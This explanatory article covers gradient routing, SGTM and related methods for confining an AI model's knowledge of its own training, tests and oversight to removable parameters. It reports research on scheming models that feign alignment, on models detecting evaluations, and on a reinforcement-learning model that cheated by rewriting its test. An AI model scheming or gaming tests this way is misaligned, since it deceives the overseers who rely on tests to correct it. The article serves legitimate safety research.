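# Gradient Routing: Confining a Model's Knowledge of Its Own Situation to Removable Parameters

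## What situational knowledge is and why remove it

Gradient routing is a way of training a neural network in which the developer chooses which parts of the network each piece of training data can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed it in *Gradient Routing* (2024), partly as a way to remove knowledge from a network. If all the text on a subject changes only one known part of the network, the developer can delete that part after training, which should remove what the network learned about the subject.

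Situational knowledge is what a model knows about being an AI model, how its developers trained and tested it, and how they deploy and oversee it. A developer might want to remove this knowledge. The known experiments with gradient routing removed knowledge of other subjects, such as virology and children's stories that mention trees, so any conclusions we draw from them about situational knowledge are inferences.

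### How a language model learns

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls.

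The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. If L is the loss and θ is a parameter, the slope ∂L/∂θ gives the direction and rate at which L changes when θ increases slightly. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one sweep from the output back to the input. A training step computes the gradient on a batch of text and moves every parameter slightly downhill, replacing θ with θ − η·∂L/∂θ, where η is a small step size. Training repeats this step a very large number of times.

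Developers usually train a model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns most of what it knows from a very large general corpus. Fine-tuning then trains it on smaller, selected material, for instance to make it follow instructions or work in a specialty. Fine-tuning often includes reinforcement learning, in which a score for the model's own outputs replaces the next-token loss.

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks with two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, so a prediction can use a name from three sentences back. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately, through many small units called neurons. In Cloud and colleagues' language-model experiments, the parameters set aside for deletion are mainly in MLP layers.

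### What a model can know about its own situation

Situational knowledge covers a range of facts, and they differ in how easily a developer could find the text that teaches them:

- Facts about language models in general: that gradient descent adjusts their parameters, that companies fine-tune them on human ratings, that testing comes before release.
- Facts about this model: which company built it, what architecture it has, whether the present conversation belongs to training, to a test or to ordinary use.
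- Facts about its tests: what a published safety benchmark contains and how graders score the answers.
- Facts about its oversight: that a monitoring program may read its outputs, that researchers can probe its internal activations, and what they would do if they found something wrong.

Researchers have begun to write separate tests for such facts. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) includes one task that tests whether a model can tell where it is in the development pipeline and another that tests whether it can spot a monitoring script in its environment.

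Most of the literature uses the term situational awareness, which covers both the knowledge and the ability to use it. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, set three conditions for it: the model knows in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it; it can recognise which of these stages it is in; and this knowledge is self-locating, meaning the model connects it to itself. They explain the last condition with an amnesiac Brad Pitt who reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication for a severe illness. He now knows this fact but will not look for the pills until he realises that he might be Brad Pitt.

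The self-locating condition is a problem for any method that works on text. A developer can identify the papers that explain how safety tests work, but no document contains the thought "this is about me". Berglund and colleagues consider it plausible that a large enough model would arrive at that thought anyway, because a picture of the world that includes the model is more accurate than one that leaves it out. At best, removing text deprives the model of facts to connect to the thought.

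Some experimental evidence suggests that withholding situational knowledge from a model would matter. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, answers every question in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. They then prompted the models to reply as Pangolin, without mentioning German, and checked the language of the replies. The models failed when trained on a single wording of each description but began to succeed with 300 paraphrases of each, and larger models did better. They had some success even when the prompt named only Pangolin's fictitious maker, which required combining two facts from different documents. Similarly, a model that has read about a safety test could act on that description when it encounters the test, even if nothing in the prompt refers to the description. The models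 in the experiment were GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, both far weaker than any model a developer would now worry about.

The best measurements of current models' situational knowledge cover one narrow part of it, the ability to tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked closed questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. Their score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

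For each model, Li and colleagues picked the set of up to five questions that worked best, and they regard the resulting figures as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. A model might also do well from style alone. Differences between the models that wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed, and these differences are unrelated to knowing how developers run tests.

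*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models, none later than 2025, with 36 engineers, doctoral students and high-school pupils. The median model beat the human groups on only one of the 13 abilities compared, judging what stage of development a text came from. Situational knowledge already interferes with safety work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model remarked so often that it was being evaluated.

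### Why a developer might want it gone

The main reason to remove situational knowledge is the risk of scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims during training and testing in order to pursue other aims later. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, lists three conditions for scheming. The model must understand that it is a model in training and what the training rewards. It must care about consequences beyond the current episode, the stretch of activity that training scores. And it must believe that scoring well now will give it, or other AIs, more power to pursue its aims later. The first condition is situational knowledge, and scheming requires it because a model that doesn't know training exists cannot decide to behave well in order to get through it.

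*The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023), a blog post, lists what a model would need to know to carry out this deception. It would have to know that its aims differ from its developers', that they would switch it off if they found out, and that it is probably being tested. It would also have to know what its observers consider good behaviour and how to recognise real deployment. If the developers inspect its internal activations, it would need a rough idea of how such inspection works. A model's goals are very hard for developers to see or control, but they choose the text it trains on, so this knowledge is an attractive place to intervene.

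None of this comes from an experiment that removed the knowledge and found that scheming disappeared. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts situational awareness among the capabilities relevant to a loss of human control, and describes research on whether it can be prevented as still in its early stages. Scheming may also require little of this knowledge. Carlsmith points out that a model could decide, without knowing who it is or what year it is, that it will do best by performing well on the training signal and gathering information later. If he is right, removing the model's knowledge of its name and maker would achieve little unless its general knowledge about training were removed too.

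Removing situational knowledge is most appealing for AI research assistants. Developers hope to give these assistants a lot of safety work, and a scheming one could undermine the research meant to catch it. Much of this work may not require a model that understands its own situation. Carlsmith mentions coding, interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings) and patching security holes as tasks for which situational awareness seems less clearly necessary.

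In a talk also titled *Gradient Routing*, Alex Turner (2024), who supervised the work of Cloud and colleagues, motivated the method with the example of a model trained to help with machine learning research. Such a model may learn to model human psychology because this helps it predict the next token. Turner would like the help without a model that is "thinking so much about how to game us". His example concerns knowledge of people, but situational knowledge is related, since gaming the overseers requires some understanding of them and of the system through which they act on the model. Turner's experiments covered neither kind of knowledge.

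### The case against removal

The obvious objection to removing this knowledge is that an assistant must know what safety tests are to improve them, and how training works to do machine learning research. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* proposes leaving the material out of pretraining, screening the resulting model for safety, and only then fine-tuning it on alignment research, while still withholding the exact test protocols. This helps if the screening is good, but the fine-tuning deliberately reintroduces machine learning text, which may bring back some of the removed knowledge.

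A narrower target would ease the conflict. The blog post's crudest version drops whole discussion forums and all machine learning preprints, and its author guesses this would remove about 80% of the offending material. A commenter on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong, *The case for removing alignment and ML research*, thought this far too blunt and suggested having a language model search the corpus for narrow topics, such as how developers will test AIs for deception. Only the narrow version looks workable for a research assistant, which needs general facts about language models to do its job. But Carlsmith's point about the schemer with minimal knowledge is also strongest against this version.

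The other objection is that a capable model will work out what is missing. Carlsmith thinks that the more sophisticated a model is, the harder it becomes to stop it from inferring hidden information from what it does receive. An assistant with live internet access can also read about itself. Training may teach a model some of this information even without documents. Li and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how its tasks would be judged during reinforcement learning meant only to raise its capabilities. This is weak evidence that training alone is enough, because o3 had presumably read plenty about tests and rewards beforehand. It is unknown whether a model without that reading would begin to reason the same way. The blog post concedes that a superintelligent system might fill the gaps, but holds that removal takes little enough effort to be worth trying anyway.

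### Three ways to remove knowledge

In data filtering, the developer searches the corpus before training for target text, which contains the knowledge to be removed, and trains only on the rest, the general text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this on text about biological threats. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models still resisted after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text. In a later note, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien describes a study of how much popular pretraining corpora discuss AI safety, including test and control protocols, with the aim of filtering that discussion out. Filtering depends on finding the target text, and it struggles where wanted and unwanted knowledge overlap. Cloud and colleagues note that a model might learn enough from general biology to build a weapon, and that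 a filter broad enough to prevent this would leave the model useless at biology.

In post-hoc unlearning, the developer takes a model already trained on all the data and trains it further to erase part of its knowledge. One such method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), corrupts the model's internal representations of the target text and is meant to leave its other representations unchanged. Post-hoc unlearning avoids repeating the pretraining, but the knowledge often remains in the model and returns after a little retraining.

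In gradient routing, the model trains on the target text along with everything else, and the whole network helps predict it, but masks on the gradient let that text update only certain parameters, called the removable parameters. The rest are called shared parameters. After training, the developer ablates the removable parameters by setting them to zero or switching their module off. Turner's reason for using routing is that punishing a model for showing a capability can reward it for keeping the capability and hiding it. Routing doesn't create this incentive, because the model learns the material in the ordinary way and the developer controls only which parameters store it. This would be an advantage for situational knowledge, since a model that has learned to hide what it knows about its overseers is close to what the developer was trying to prevent.

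## Deciding which text to route

Gradient routing requires a label on each piece of training text, because the label determines which parameters the text can update. To assign labels, the developer searches the corpus much as in data filtering, using keyword lists or a classifier, a small model that scores how likely a text is to be target text. Unlike filtering, which can only keep or drop a text, routing has a third option for text the developer is unsure about.

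### Three classes of text

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) divides the corpus into three parts. Text that the classifier labels as target with high confidence updates only the removable parameters. Text that it labels as general with high confidence trains the network with the removable parameters switched off, so that the shared parameters learn to work without them. The remaining text is left unlabelled and trains the whole network as usual.

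They tried this on two tasks: removing Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in two languages, and removing biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia.

| Class | Bilingual stories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Confident target text | All the Spanish, when labels are perfect | Articles classified as biology (3.7% of tokens) |
| Confident general text | 25% of the English | 10% of the other articles |
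| Unlabelled text | 75% of the English | 90% of the other articles |

The developer doesn't have to be sure how to classify most of the corpus. In both experiments, the confident general text was sampled at random from the text outside the target, without regard to the classifier's confidence. Choosing it by confidence would probably yield text such as recipes and match reports, which would give the shared parameters little training in handling machine learning text on their own. For a research assistant, it might be worth checking some machine learning text by hand and adding it to this class.

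Labels are much easier to get when text on a subject has already been collected in one place. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a version of routing that keeps each removable subject in a separate module. GRAM labels each batch of text by the dataset it comes from, such as a repository of biomedical papers for virology or the Lisp portion of a large code collection. Roland and colleagues assume that every label is right in all their experiments except one, in which half the labels are missing. Text that conveys situational knowledge has not been collected in this way, so a developer would need a classifier to find it, and the classifier would mislabel some text.

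### What a wrong label costs

Two numbers describe a classifier's mistakes. Recall is the share of the target text that it finds, and precision is the share of the text it flags that really is target text. Suppose a corpus of 1 billion tokens contains 2% target text, or 20 million tokens, and the classifier has 98% recall and 44% precision:

- It finds 0.98 × 20 million = 19.6 million tokens of target text and misses 0.4 million.
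- It flags 19.6 million ÷ 0.44 ≈ 44.5 million tokens in all.
- Of those, 44.5 − 19.6 = 24.9 million are useful general text.

The percentages come from Shilov and colleagues, who attribute them to a classifier of hazardous biology. The original source, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), reports them for a cruder tool that flagged any document containing at least two keywords from a list of 6,178. The figures in its table imply that about 36% of the test documents were target text, so precision could be very different in a corpus where target text makes up 2%.

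Precision also depends on how rare the target is. In the example, the classifier wrongly flags about 2.5% of the general text. With the same error rate and recall, but a target that made up only 0.2% of the corpus, it would correctly flag 1.96 million tokens and wrongly flag about 25.4 million, a precision of about 7%. A narrow target such as descriptions of safety tests could easily be that rare.

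Filtering removes the 24.9 million useful tokens before training. The loss is similar under routing, because what the model learns from those tokens goes into the removable parameters and disappears at ablation. This loss is small compared with the 980 million tokens of general text, but it is concentrated in text that resembles the target, where a classifier makes most of its mistakes. If the corpus held 50 million tokens of ordinary machine learning text and all the mistakes fell there, the assistant would lose half of it.

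The methods differ in how they treat the 0.4 million missed tokens. Filtering leaves them in the training data as general text, so the model learns from them what the developer wanted to remove. Routing treats them as unlabelled text, and what the model learns from them may still go mainly into the removable parameters. The developer therefore has reason to label only the text that the classifier identifies as target text with high confidence. With a stricter threshold that gave, say, 70% recall and 90% precision, the classifier would flag 15.6 million tokens, only 1.6 million of them useful general text, and would leave 6 million tokens of target text unlabelled. Whether the stricter threshold is better depends on how much the shared parameters learn from those 6 million tokens.

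O'Brien and colleagues made the opposite choice and set a low threshold, which is sensible for a filter because nothing else stops the text it misses. For the last part of pretraining, they trained a second classifier to review the documents their keyword list had flagged. It removed any document with a chunk that scored above 0.0105. Even so, the review reduced the share of documents removed at this stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. A developer using routing could keep this two-step process but set the threshold much higher.

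Shilov and colleagues tested how label quality affects routing and filtering by simulating classifiers that missed varying shares of the Spanish in the bilingual stories and wrongly flagged varying shares of the English. At most settings short of perfect recall, routing removed more Spanish than filtering did, and its advantage was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. Routing also damaged the model's English more at most settings, especially when the labels were nearly perfect, so a developer with an excellent classifier has little reason to prefer it. Labels for situational knowledge will probably be poor, which favours routing, but the simulation may overstate its advantage. Children's stories are much alike, so the simulated mistakes could have little pattern. A real classifier would tend to miss whole types of text, such as fiction, and these might be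 too unlike the labelled examples for routing to make up for the omission.

### Text about AI in a real corpus

Situational knowledge appears in many kinds of writing. Model documentation describes a model's maker and architecture, and research papers describe how developers train and test models. A comment in a code repository may explain how a grading script scores answers. News stories report what a company did when a model misbehaved, and a novel about a machine that behaves well only while its engineers are watching conveys the idea of deceiving overseers without technical terms. A keyword search would easily find the documentation but might miss the novel.

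Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) attempted a similar search in *Alignment Pretraining*. To test whether the way people write about AI affects how models trained on that writing behave, they built a keyword filter to remove most of it from a pretraining corpus. The filter removed any document containing at least one of 221 terms, including the names of AI companies and safety organisations, fictional machines such as HAL 9000, and technical terms such as "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and "transformer". It also removed documents that combined one of 128 terms for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", with one of 336 other terms, such as "manipulates" or "extinction".

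Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents by hand to check the filter. They wanted it to catch all 230 that showed AI or other nonhuman minds in conflict with people while removing less than 10% of the corpus. The final keyword list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining text, leaving 453.5 billion of 500 billion tokens, and 7.88% of the text for a shorter second stage. Since they designed the list around those 230 documents, its success on them is weak evidence of what it would miss elsewhere. They accepted low precision in exchange for high recall, and think keyword rules like theirs are probably unsuitable for training a production model.

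The filter's most common triggers were technical terms, including "machine learning", "neural networks" and "transformers". The flagged text was mostly about science, software, biology, and military or government matters. Filtering this way risks removing machine learning knowledge that a developer wants to keep. A list that removes every document containing "transformer" removes a large part of what a research assistant should be trained on, and presumably some articles about electrical transformers.

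Tice and colleagues then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered corpora, repeating some of the remaining text to replace what they had removed. They asked the models 4,174 questions, each prefaced with a statement that the model was an AI assistant and each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. On questions based on blog posts, essays and podcasts, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On questions based on a textbook, the figures were 40% and 22%. After further training to follow instructions, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven general benchmarks and the unfiltered model 0.49.

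These results show that a developer can remove most text about AI from a large corpus with little loss of general ability. The questions measured which actions the filtered model preferred, so they don't show whether it knew less about its own situation. It is also unclear how useful the model would be for machine learning research, because the benchmarks cover things like school mathematics and factual recall.

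The case for removal is complicated by another result. Adding synthetic documents about AIs behaving well, roughly 1% of the training tokens, reduced misaligned choices on the first set of questions from 45% to 9% without any filtering. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers deceiving its developers or seizing power and decides against it, and they are presumably a good way to teach a model about its situation. A developer who wanted a model to learn the good behavior but not the situation would have to write documents that revealed little about the situation, which may not be possible. Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering some text, such as detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, because it could help a model infer when someone is reading that reasoning.

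### Documents or single tokens

One document the keyword filter removed is a podcast transcript. Nearly all of the excerpt that Tice and colleagues reproduce advertises a free course on professional networking. Only the last few lines are relevant, where a guest says that humans would be in permanent, genocidal conflict with any equally intelligent species. When the label applies to the whole document, the filter removes the advertisement along with the remark.

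Labeling whole documents also misses relevant passages. Shilov and colleagues gave each Wikipedia article the single topic that the classifier scored highest, so any biology in an article classified as medicine counted as general text. Document labels are likely to miss situational knowledge in the same way, for example when a long article on a company's finances contains one paragraph about its testing practices.

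A developer could label single tokens instead. The loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients:

∇L = ∇L₁ + ∇L₂ + … + ∇Lₙ

The developer can therefore restrict each term separately. The guest's remark would update only the removable parameters, and the advertisement would train the rest of the network as usual.

It is hard to decide which tokens to label. Roland and colleagues found that switching off the module for a subject increased loss mainly on a small number of tokens specific to that subject. Virology has many words that occur almost nowhere else, but situational knowledge is often expressed in ordinary words, as in "a second model reads every transcript before release", which describes an oversight system. A labeller would have to understand such sentences across a billion tokens and mark every token that conveys the fact,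 since any it missed would still train the shared parameters.

Labelling passages looks like a reasonable compromise. The second classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used already scored long documents in chunks, but it flagged the whole document if any chunk scored high. For routing, the developer could use shorter chunks and label each one separately.

### When the same sentence teaches both

Smaller units don't help when a single sentence contains both the knowledge to be removed and the knowledge to be kept. For example, a sentence might say that developers train models on human ratings and that a model can earn high ratings by flattering the rater. A research assistant needs to know this to design better training, but a scheming model could use it to work out what its training rewards. The developer can label the sentence target text, in which case the research assistant loses the knowledge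 at ablation, or general text, in which case the scheming model keeps it.

This is the entanglement problem, which Roland and colleagues list first among the limitations of their work. They say that when the capabilities to remove overlap substantially with those to keep, clean separation may be impossible by any method. That includes filtering, because the overlap is in the knowledge itself.

The Wikipedia experiment gives some idea of how much routing harms subjects close to the one it targets. For each finished model, Shilov and colleagues measured the fraction of a normal training run that would produce the same loss, called the compute ratio. On medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, the subjects closest to biology, a filter that removed only the biology articles scored 0.93. Routing with the same label scored 0.62, so it did considerably more damage to these subjects. A filter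 that removed the neighbouring subjects as well scored 0.33. Part of the damage from routing may have occurred because it also removed more biology, including some that the model would otherwise have learned from articles on medicine. But for a research assistant, the subject closest to situational knowledge is machine learning, and a ratio of 0.62 there would be a serious drawback.

Entanglement is therefore a reason to choose a narrow target, despite Carlsmith's point about the schemer with minimal knowledge. Some specific facts are easier to separate from machine learning than general facts about training, such as a benchmark's questions and scoring rules, the setup of a particular monitoring system, or the model's name and maker.

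## How gradient masks confine learning

Once the text has labels, the developer has to ensure that target text changes only the removable parameters. Ordinary training doesn't do this, because each step updates every parameter that can lower the loss.

### A model with two parameters

Suppose a model has one shared parameter, s, and one removable parameter, r, and its prediction is s + r. The right answer for the target text is 1, and the loss is half the squared error:

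L = ½(s + r − 1)²

The slope is the same for both parameters: ∂L/∂s = ∂L/∂r = s + r − 1. If both start at 0, both slopes are −1. With a step size of 0.5, one ordinary step raises each parameter by 0.5, so s = r = 0.5 and the prediction is exactly right. If the developer then deletes r, the prediction falls to 0.5, because half of what the model learned remains in the shared parameter s.

Suppose the developer multiplies the slope for s by zero before every step. The parameter r rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and keeps approaching 1, while s stays at 0. Deleting r returns the prediction to 0, where it was before training. Learning is slower because only r changes, so the masked model predicts only 0.5 after one step.

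The mask can't remove what the model learns from general text. If general text had already raised s to 0.6, r would climb only to 0.4, and deleting r would leave 0.6. By analogy, if ordinary machine learning papers count as general text, anything a model can work out from them about its own training would probably survive the deletion.

### The general definition

A network computes its loss through a series of intermediate quantities, each calculated from earlier ones. The computation graph represents each quantity as a node, with an edge to every node computed directly from it. Backpropagation goes through the graph in reverse and finds the slope of the loss with respect to each node by adding up the contributions that come back along that node's outgoing edges.

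Cloud and colleagues define gradient routing by putting a weight on each of those contributions. The weights can differ from one piece of data to the next. Writing Dᵢ(v) for the routed slope at node v on the i-th piece of data, the rule is:

Dᵢ(v) = Σ αᵢ(v, u) · Dᵢ(u) · ∂u/∂v

The sum runs over every node u computed directly from v, and αᵢ(v, u) is the weight the developer chose for the edge from v to u on data point i. The calculation starts at the loss, where Dᵢ(L) = 1. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. A weight of 0 blocks the gradient along an edge, and a weight between 0 and 1 slows learning through it.

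A negative weight reverses learning. In the two-parameter model, a weight of −0.5 on the edge from s makes s fall while r rises, and training settles at s = −1 and r = 2. The prediction is still 1, but deleting r leaves a prediction of −1, which is further from the right answer than the untrained model's prediction.

The weights apply only when slopes travel backwards, so the network still uses all its parameters to make the prediction. The code is short. If a is the output of a layer and m is the mask, the program replaces a with

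m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no slope back. The total always equals a, whatever m is, and its slope with respect to a is m.

In practice, developers set weights more coarsely than one for every edge and every document. Cloud and colleagues masked a few layers, mostly with weights of 0 and 1, and chose the mask based on the data's label.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a network to compress each image into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it, routing the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other. A separate decoder that saw only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time. Such a clean split doesn't happen by default, since the code learned by a network trained on only five of the digits can also be used to reconstruct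 the other five. They also penalised large values in the code, which added to the masks' effect by encouraging the two halves to specialise.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

For language models, Cloud and colleagues turned the definition into a procedure with three steps:

1. Expand: add randomly initialised neurons to certain layers, the target layers. These are the removable parameters.
2. Route: train the whole network from scratch to predict the next token. On selected tokens in target text, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in the target layers to zero or even below it. Train on general text as usual.
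3. Ablate: delete the added neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on general text to repair the damage.

One test of gradient routing used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The aim was to remove what the model learned from stories containing "tree", "forest" or "woodland", or their plurals, which made up 20% of the data. When all of these stories were labeled, filtering them out of the training data removed the knowledge more durably than routing did. Routing did better than filtering when some labels were missing, but it also made the model worse at the other stories, roughly in proportion to how much text was routed.

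They then tried to confine knowledge of virology in a 700-million-parameter model. They routed only 20 tokens, among them "virus", "vaccine" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on a set of virology texts by 1.69, but it raised the loss on educational web text, where they wanted to preserve performance, by 1.94. After 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text and a short retraining on virology, the loss on web text was only 0.03 above its original level, while the virology loss was still clearly raised.

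The initial damage points to a risk in the procedure. The added neurons are switched on for all text throughout training, so nothing in that training pushes the rest of the network to work without them. Cloud and colleagues also report that the results depend heavily on which data the developer routes, where they route it, and what weights they use.

### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues' version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), trains the network to work without the removable parameters from the start. Nothing is added to the network. The developer sets aside one or more attention heads and some MLP neurons in every block, together with the weights leading into and out of them. Training then treats the three classes of text described earlier as follows:

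| Text | Prediction | Slopes | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident target text | Whole network | Set to zero for shared parameters | Removable |
| Confident general text | Removable parameters set to zero | Ordinary | Shared |
| Unlabelled text | Whole network | Ordinary | All |

The row for general text deals with the problem in Expand, Route, Ablate. Suppose the target text and the general text in the two-parameter model both depend on the same piece of grammar, represented by the answer 1, and r has already learned it from target text. If r stays on while the model reads general text, the error is zero and s learns nothing, so deleting r removes the grammar. If r is off, the slope for s is −1, and s learns the grammar too.

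The largest group of parameters that don't belong to any head or neuron is the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Shilov and colleagues normally treat them as shared, so labelled target text can't change them. In the bilingual experiment they let both languages update the embeddings, because Spanish has many tokens that English stories never use. The embeddings remain after the deletion, so the model keeps something it learned from Spanish. This exception would be a poor choice for situational knowledge, because text about a model's situation mostly uses words that general text needs too.

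### Why SGTM masks parameter gradients

Cloud and colleagues mask the gradients with respect to activations, the values that neurons produce as they process text. SGTM computes all gradients as usual, then sets those of the shared parameters to zero. Both approaches seem to stop target text from teaching the shared neurons, but they differ in which gradients they let through and how much they distort the rest of training.

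An MLP layer shows the difference. Leaving out some constants, it computes

h = f(xW₁) and y = hW₂

where x is the input, h holds the values of the neurons, f is a fixed nonlinear function, y is the output, and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. If δ is the slope of the loss with respect to y, backpropagation gives:

- slope for W₂ = hᵀδ
- slope for h = δW₂ᵀ
- slope for W₁, calculated from the slope for h

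If the developer zeroes the slope for h at the shared neurons, target text can't change the weights in W₁ that lead into those neurons. But the slope for W₂ doesn't depend on the slope for h, so target text can still change the weights that lead out of the neurons, which are shared and remain after the deletion. Target text can change the output weights of the attention heads for the same reason. Cloud and colleagues' version also leaves whole layers unmasked, so target text can change everything in them.

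Masking activations also gives the removable parameters the wrong slopes. Suppose that raising a removable parameter in an early layer changes the loss by −0.8 per unit through a shared neuron in a later layer, and by +0.3 through a removable one. The true slope is −0.5, so training should raise the parameter. If the mask blocks the path through the shared neuron, only the +0.3 is left and training lowers the parameter. In a transformer, each block adds its output to its input, so some of the signal bypasses each layer and the distortion is usually only partial. Parameter masking avoids this distortion because each removable parameter receives its true slope.

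### Why the optimizer matters

The step described earlier, θ − η·∂L/∂θ, leaves a parameter unchanged if its slope is zero. Most language models train with a more complicated rule called AdamW. For each parameter, it keeps a running average m of recent slopes and a running average v of their squares, and moves the parameter by about η·m/√v. It also shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

This means a parameter can keep moving when its slope is zero. Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues both used settings under which m keeps 90% of its value after a zero, so a shared parameter goes on moving during a batch of target text. That movement comes from earlier batches and carries no information about the target. But the zeros also shrink both averages, which changes the size of later steps. The effect is greater on a module that learns from one batch in a hundred, since almost all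 the slopes in its averages would be zeros.

Roland and colleagues use separate AdamW optimizers for the shared parameters and each removable module, an idea they credit to Shilov and colleagues. A likely reason is that the developer can then skip an optimizer when a batch isn't meant to change its parameters, which leaves those parameters and their running averages unchanged. Without skipping, separate optimizers would make little difference, because AdamW already handles each parameter individually.

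AdamW can also undo mask weights other than zero. If the developer doubles every slope a parameter receives, both m and √v double, so the parameter moves exactly as before. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* because they double the slopes that the removable parameters receive from flagged text. They solve it by calculating v from the slopes before masking, so that the doubling has its intended effect.

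Ward and colleagues also tested whether masks do anything that deletion alone would not. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle in which it could cheat, for example by rewriting the test that checked its answer. A monitor detected only the crudest way of cheating, and each attempt it flagged updated only a removable set of added neurons. Deleting those neurons after training brought cheating of every kind close to zero. When the same network was trained without masks and the same neurons were deleted, it still cheated on roughly 22% of attempts, so the masks accounted for most of the removal. However, the masks confined a habit learned late in training, and facts learned throughout pretraining may be harder to separate.

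### Memorization Sinks

Keeping target text away from the shared parameters also keeps them from learning the grammar, reasoning and other things in that text that a model could use. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tried to avoid this by letting the shared neurons learn from all the training text. They wanted to stop models from memorising particular documents that appear many times in the training data.

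They first tested strict masks, under which repeated documents updated only one group of MLP neurons and all other documents updated only the rest. Even with all its neurons in place, the resulting model was clearly worse at predicting new text than an ordinary one. Removing the memorisation neurons made it worse still, and the damage grew as training went on. They attribute this to co-adaptation, in which the general neurons learn while the memorisation neurons are active and come to depend on them. In a simplified network, they proved that deleting the memorisation neuron doesn't give the same result as training without the memorised example.

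These tests are evidence against strict masks in general, but weaker evidence against SGTM. SGTM switches off the removable parameters for some of the general text and lets unlabelled text train the whole network. Ghosal and colleagues did neither with their strict masks.

In their own method, 70% of the neurons in each MLP layer are always active, and the others form a pool of memorisation sinks. Each document's identifier selects 30% of the pool, and those same sinks are active whenever the document appears. The document can also change the shared neurons, because no mask blocks those updates. Training constantly reinforces what many documents have in common, but the exact wording of one document tends to fade from the shared neurons while the model trains on others. The document's own sinks keep the wording because they are mostly off during that time. The shared neurons also have less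 chance to depend on any one sink, because each sink is active for only some documents. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool.

On children's stories, the model with its sinks deleted predicted new text about as well as an ordinary model. The ordinary model memorised the repeated stories almost perfectly, with a loss near zero. In the model with sinks, deleting them raised the loss on the repeated stories to about two thirds of the level for a model that had not memorised them. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the method closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones, so a good deal of memorised text remained in the shared neurons. The method still worked when up to 10% of the repetitions had wrong identifiers, but it isolated memorisation much less well when half were wrong.

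Ghosal and colleagues suggest that the method could use identifiers for topics instead of single documents, which would make it more like SGTM. I doubt the method would work well for general situational knowledge. Thousands of documents explain that developers test models before release, so the shared neurons would keep relearning this the same way they learn grammar. The method seems better suited to text with one fixed wording, such as the questions in a particular safety benchmark.

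### The Wikipedia experiment

In their main test of SGTM, which was removing biology knowledge, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, about 137 million of them from biology articles. They set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each of the model's 16 blocks. Based on the dimensions they give, about 4.2 million parameters were removable, less than 2% of the model.

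They compared SGTM with the two filters mentioned earlier. The weak filter dropped only the biology articles, and the strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the others, so they processed more of the remaining text. The test articles covered biology, the three neighbouring subjects, and general subjects such as culture, geography and history.

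Any method can raise the loss on biology by making the model worse at everything, so Shilov and colleagues compared the models' biology loss at points in training where their loss on other subjects was the same. SGTM did better than both filters, whether they matched the models on general subjects or on neighbouring ones. They found much the same pattern when they removed articles on the military and warfare instead.

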